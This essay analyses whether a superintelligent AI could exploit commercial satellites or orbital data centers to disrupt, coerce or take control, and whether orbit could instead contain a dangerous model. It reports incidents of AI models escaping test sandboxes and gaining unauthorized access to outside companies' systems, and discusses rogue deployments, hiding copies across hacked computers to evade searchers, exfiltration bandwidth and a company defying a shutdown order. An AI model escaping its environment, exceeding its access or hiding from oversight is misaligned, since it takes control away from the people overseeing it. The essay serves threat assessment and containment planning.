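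An AI looking for computers to run on would find almost none worth taking over in orbit today. Google's prototype satellite can use one of its four chips for about 20 minutes at a time. But an AI might want to use the thousands of other satellites that people on the ground depend on for navigation, communications and images.

A writer with a background in space science analyzed this possibility in 2026, after more than 100 hours of reading reports and papers. The study is a reasoned scenario, with no experiment or simulation. In it, a superintelligent AI, one far better than people at intellectual work, has some control over several hundred to several thousand commercial satellites belonging to 10 to 15 operators. The AI can't take over well-protected military satellites. It can do simple internet tasks that would take a competent person about ten minutes, but it has no robots, land or human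 agents.

The study distinguishes three levels of AI power. Disruption means temporary chaos, coercion means forcing people to do particular things, and control means being able to dictate policy for a long time. It then covers what each kind of satellite would contribute.

| Satellite service | What the AI could gain | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation and timing | Widespread disruption of flights, phone networks and trading, and some leverage from offering to stop | Backup clocks and ground-based radio beacons |
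| Communications and broadcasting | Confusion in places that rely on satellites, such as Pacific island states | Satellites carry less than 5 percent of the world's communications |
| Images of the Earth | Intelligence for blackmail, trading or influencing a war | The best commercial images can't identify a face, and governments can move activities out of sight |

According to the study, satellite images would be a strong means of coercion, and broadcasting would be least effective against rich countries, which have plenty of cables. The study concludes that satellites alone would let the AI cause disruption easily, coerce people to a limited extent and control a few areas for a time. They probably would not give it lasting control, because governments could repair the damage and switch to backups, while the AI could not replace the satellites it lost. The study predicts that satellites would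 be most useful to an AI that also had other ways to gain power.

### How well that conclusion holds up

The point about replacement is sound and agrees with what is known about how satellites wear out. But it follows almost directly from the assumptions, because an AI confined to equipment it can't replace will lose a long contest with opponents who can replace theirs.

The comparison of costs is weaker. The study puts the damage from losing GPS at about $1 billion a day in the United States, compared with $9.6 billion a day for the COVID-19 pandemic, and infers that the country could absorb the loss. The GPS figure comes from a 2019 report by RTI International, a research institute, which estimated that a 30-day outage would cost $16 billion to $45 billion, or $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion a day. A 2023 British government estimate puts the cost of seven days without satellite navigation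 at £7.64 billion, or about £1.1 billion a day, in an economy roughly an eighth the size of America's. Scaled to the American economy, this would be around $11 billion a day, more than the pandemic cost. The two estimates probably count different things, but the gap is too large for the lower one to be very reassuring.

The study is also too pessimistic about GPS. The US military runs the GPS satellites, and the study assumes that the AI can't take over military satellites. The AI would therefore have to use commercial satellites to interfere with GPS signals, and most of them have no transmitters for those frequencies. It might disrupt GPS locally, but a complete outage would be very difficult to cause under the study's own assumptions.

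The scenario also offers little reason for an AI to escape to space. An AI able to break into a dozen satellite companies could presumably break into banks, power companies and data centers as well. According to the study, it would probably have more direct ways to harm people, including biological weapons. Satellites would give some additional power to an AI that was already extremely dangerous, and it could use them while running entirely on Earth.

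### An operator that ignores an order to stop

If a government ordered a company to end a project to build a more capable AI and the company moved the work to its satellites, the company would need enough computing in orbit, staff willing to keep sending commands, and a control center that the government couldn't take over. It would also have to keep paying for all this, and it would need new launches if the work lasted more than a few years.

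Orbital computers could do only part of the work of developing a new AI model. AI agents can read papers, write code and analyze results, since these tasks only require running a finished model. Links between satellites are still too slow for training a new model at the largest scale. A company could perhaps prepare a new model in orbit, but it would have to train the model on the ground, where officials could find the site and cut off its power.

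The staff and managers would also still be on the ground, where a court could jail them for contempt and police could enter the control center. But DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the AI Kill Switch Act would still depend on companies' cooperation. If a company refuses to shut down an AI on its satellites, the government can't cut off the satellites' electricity. It needs someone who can send the right command, or a shutdown timer that was on board before the dispute began.

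Orbit would therefore give a defiant company time that an ordinary data center couldn't. The delay might last only days if officials were ready to take over the control center, but much longer if they had no access to the keys. Fines might not shorten it, since the bill's maximum of $20 million a day is close to the daily cost of a gigawatt of orbital computing, which is about $19 million if launch costs $100 per kilogram and $26 million if it costs $250.

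A company protected by a foreign government would need satellites less. That government could host an ordinary data center, which would be easier to repair, much better for training and riskier for other countries to attack. Orbit would help such a company mainly if the government had too little electricity or couldn't get permission to build.

### What present AI systems have done

The scenarios in which an AI acts for itself require a system that would defy its operator and could do so without being stopped. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers. OpenAI (2026) reports that Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion.

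The incident makes it more plausible that an AI could break into a satellite operator's ground systems, because both companies affected were technology firms with their own security teams. It is much weaker evidence that an AI would try to escape from people. The models appear to have been pursuing a good test result, and OpenAI could still turn them off. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the most capable one, a research prototype.

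Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have done this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One case happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August, even though it had transcripts of everything its models had done. Someone whose computers an AI was secretly using might take longer to notice.

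METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, used access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents at those companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that they plausibly could start small ones, but could not make them highly robust against security measures. METR expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. These agents would not need a satellite, because they would be hiding inside AI companies, which already have the chips and the model weights.

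In October, METR published another assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment (their pursuit of goals that people did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or to training the models to behave well. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, which they considered far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

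This kind of reassurance weakens as models improve. In November, METR had much more access to Anthropic's data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities needed for AI research are getting harder to measure. The first Starmind satellites will probably carry more capable models than any METR reviewed, so its 2026 findings are weak evidence of how those models would behave in orbit.

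### Hiding on Earth

An AI that had escaped its developer could run on computers it had hacked or rented under a false identity. The table compares these options with running on a satellite, assuming the AI needs eight chips.

| | Rented or stolen computers on Earth | A data center in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Eight chips among about 20 million | Radar can locate every satellite |
| Cost | About $210,000 a year at $3 per chip-hour, or nothing if stolen | Similar per chip if launch becomes cheap, but the smallest purchase is a whole satellite |
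| Repair | The data center's staff replace broken parts | Broken parts stay broken |
| People and money | Available through any internet connection | Available only through a few links |
| Shutdown | Easy once someone knows which computers to turn off | Easy if commands work, otherwise slow or violent |

Cost would give an AI little reason to choose space over Earth. Eight chips and their servers draw about 8 kilowatts. At Forethought's prices, owning them costs about $60,000 a year on the ground with grid power, and $56,000 in orbit if launch costs $100 per kilogram. But an AI on Earth wouldn't need to own chips, because it could rent eight for an afternoon. It could also rent time on somebody else's satellite, though the operator could end the contract just as a cloud company could.

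Access to people and money would matter more. An AI with an ordinary internet connection could sell services, pay for more computing and persuade people to help it. An AI on a satellite could do none of this once the operator had cut the satellite off. It would also lose the free labor of technicians, who keep data centers working without knowing what every customer is running.

The greatest advantage of Earth is that copies are hard to find. If investigators have a probability p of finding each copy, and each search is independent, their chance of finding all n copies is

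pⁿ

If there were 100 copies of an AI and searchers had a 99 percent chance of finding each one, they would find them all only 37 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of finding them all, they would need a 99.9 percent chance of finding each one. These figures assume that the searches are independent, whereas in practice the traces left by one copy might lead to others. But a surviving copy could make new ones within minutes, wherever it found enough chips.

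A satellite's location is already public or soon discovered, and a fleet can't grow without launches. People trying to stop an AI in orbit would therefore know where all the hardware was, though they might not be able to turn it off. On the ground, they could turn off any computer they found but might never find them all. The ground looks much safer for an AI with any skill at concealment, so the fifth premise is probably false for the satellites that companies now plan.

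### When space could be the better refuge

An AI could keep copies of itself both on Earth and in orbit. The copy in orbit might survive a crackdown that removed the AI from data centers on Earth. For example, governments might agree to shut down all large AI computers temporarily. Inspectors could visit data centers to confirm that they were off, but a satellite that no longer responded to commands would keep running on solar power. When the computers on Earth were turned back on, the copy in orbit could try to transmit itself to them.

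Orbit is an expensive place to store a backup. A one-terabyte model fits on a pocket-sized drive, and nobody can count all such drives. The satellite's advantage over a drive is that its copy could stay active, whereas a stored file does nothing until a person or a program loads it onto suitable chips. The satellite would still need someone on the ground to receive its signal.

Better control of chips on Earth could make orbit more attractive to an AI trying to escape oversight. If every new chip on the ground reported its location and stopped working without a valid license, the AI would have fewer places to hide, and chips in orbit without those features would be much more useful to it. Governments could prevent this by requiring the same features in chips before they are launched.

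The balance could also shift toward space in the later 2030s if most new computing were built there, which Forethought thinks is credible. An AI might then already be in orbit because its developer ran it there, and people might hesitate to shut down satellites that hospitals and banks depended on. If lunar industry made its own advanced chips, the AI could also replace its hardware as it wore out.

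### Using orbit to contain an AI

The features that make orbit a poor refuge for an AI could make it a good place to keep a dangerous one. Nobody can walk up to a satellite, and designers can limit how it communicates. Forethought is mainly interested in preventing the theft of model weights. RAND, an American research institute, has defined security levels for AI developers, the highest of which is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by a powerful government. No existing facility meets that level, and a task force studying it estimates that reaching it would take at least five years and substantial government support.

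Two of the hardest threats to stop in RAND's framework are insiders and people with physical access to the computers. A satellite nearly removes both, because it has no staff or visitors. The operator could also leave out docking ports and external data connections, so a visiting spacecraft would have nothing to plug into. If the operator sent the weights up after launch, it could design the system so they never had to come back down, as Forethought suggests.

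A slow downlink would also make it harder for the AI to copy itself out. If 70 chips each write 1,000 tokens per second at four bytes per token, the satellite needs about 2.2 megabits per second to send the text. At that speed, sending a trillion-byte model would take 41 days, even if the satellite sent nothing else. An operator that monitored the link would have plenty of time to notice. But an inter-satellite link of 100 gigabits per second could move the same model in 80 seconds, so a satellite meant for containment couldn't have one.

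Even over a slow link, the AI could still deceive the people reading its answers or give them a harmful program to run. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face came from an environment the company described as highly isolated, which is a reason to distrust any isolation that depends on software working as intended.

The ground segment and the factory that built the satellite would also remain exposed. If the developer trained the model on the ground, it would probably keep a copy there, and a thief could steal that copy instead of the one in orbit. Training the model in orbit would avoid this, if it ever became practical.

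Isolation would also hinder the people responsible for the AI. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff could lock the prototype away and examine the computers it had used. The operator of a faulty satellite could isolate and examine the AI only through the same few links that were supposed to contain it. If those links failed, the AI would be cut off, but nobody could find out what it was doing or be sure that it would stay cut off.

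A guarded building with no outside network would isolate an AI at least as well as a satellite, and someone inside could cut its power. Because people work there, the building might be more vulnerable to theft, but it would be better for controlling the AI. Commercial orbital data centers would be worse than either for containment, because their operators want fast links and as many customers as possible.
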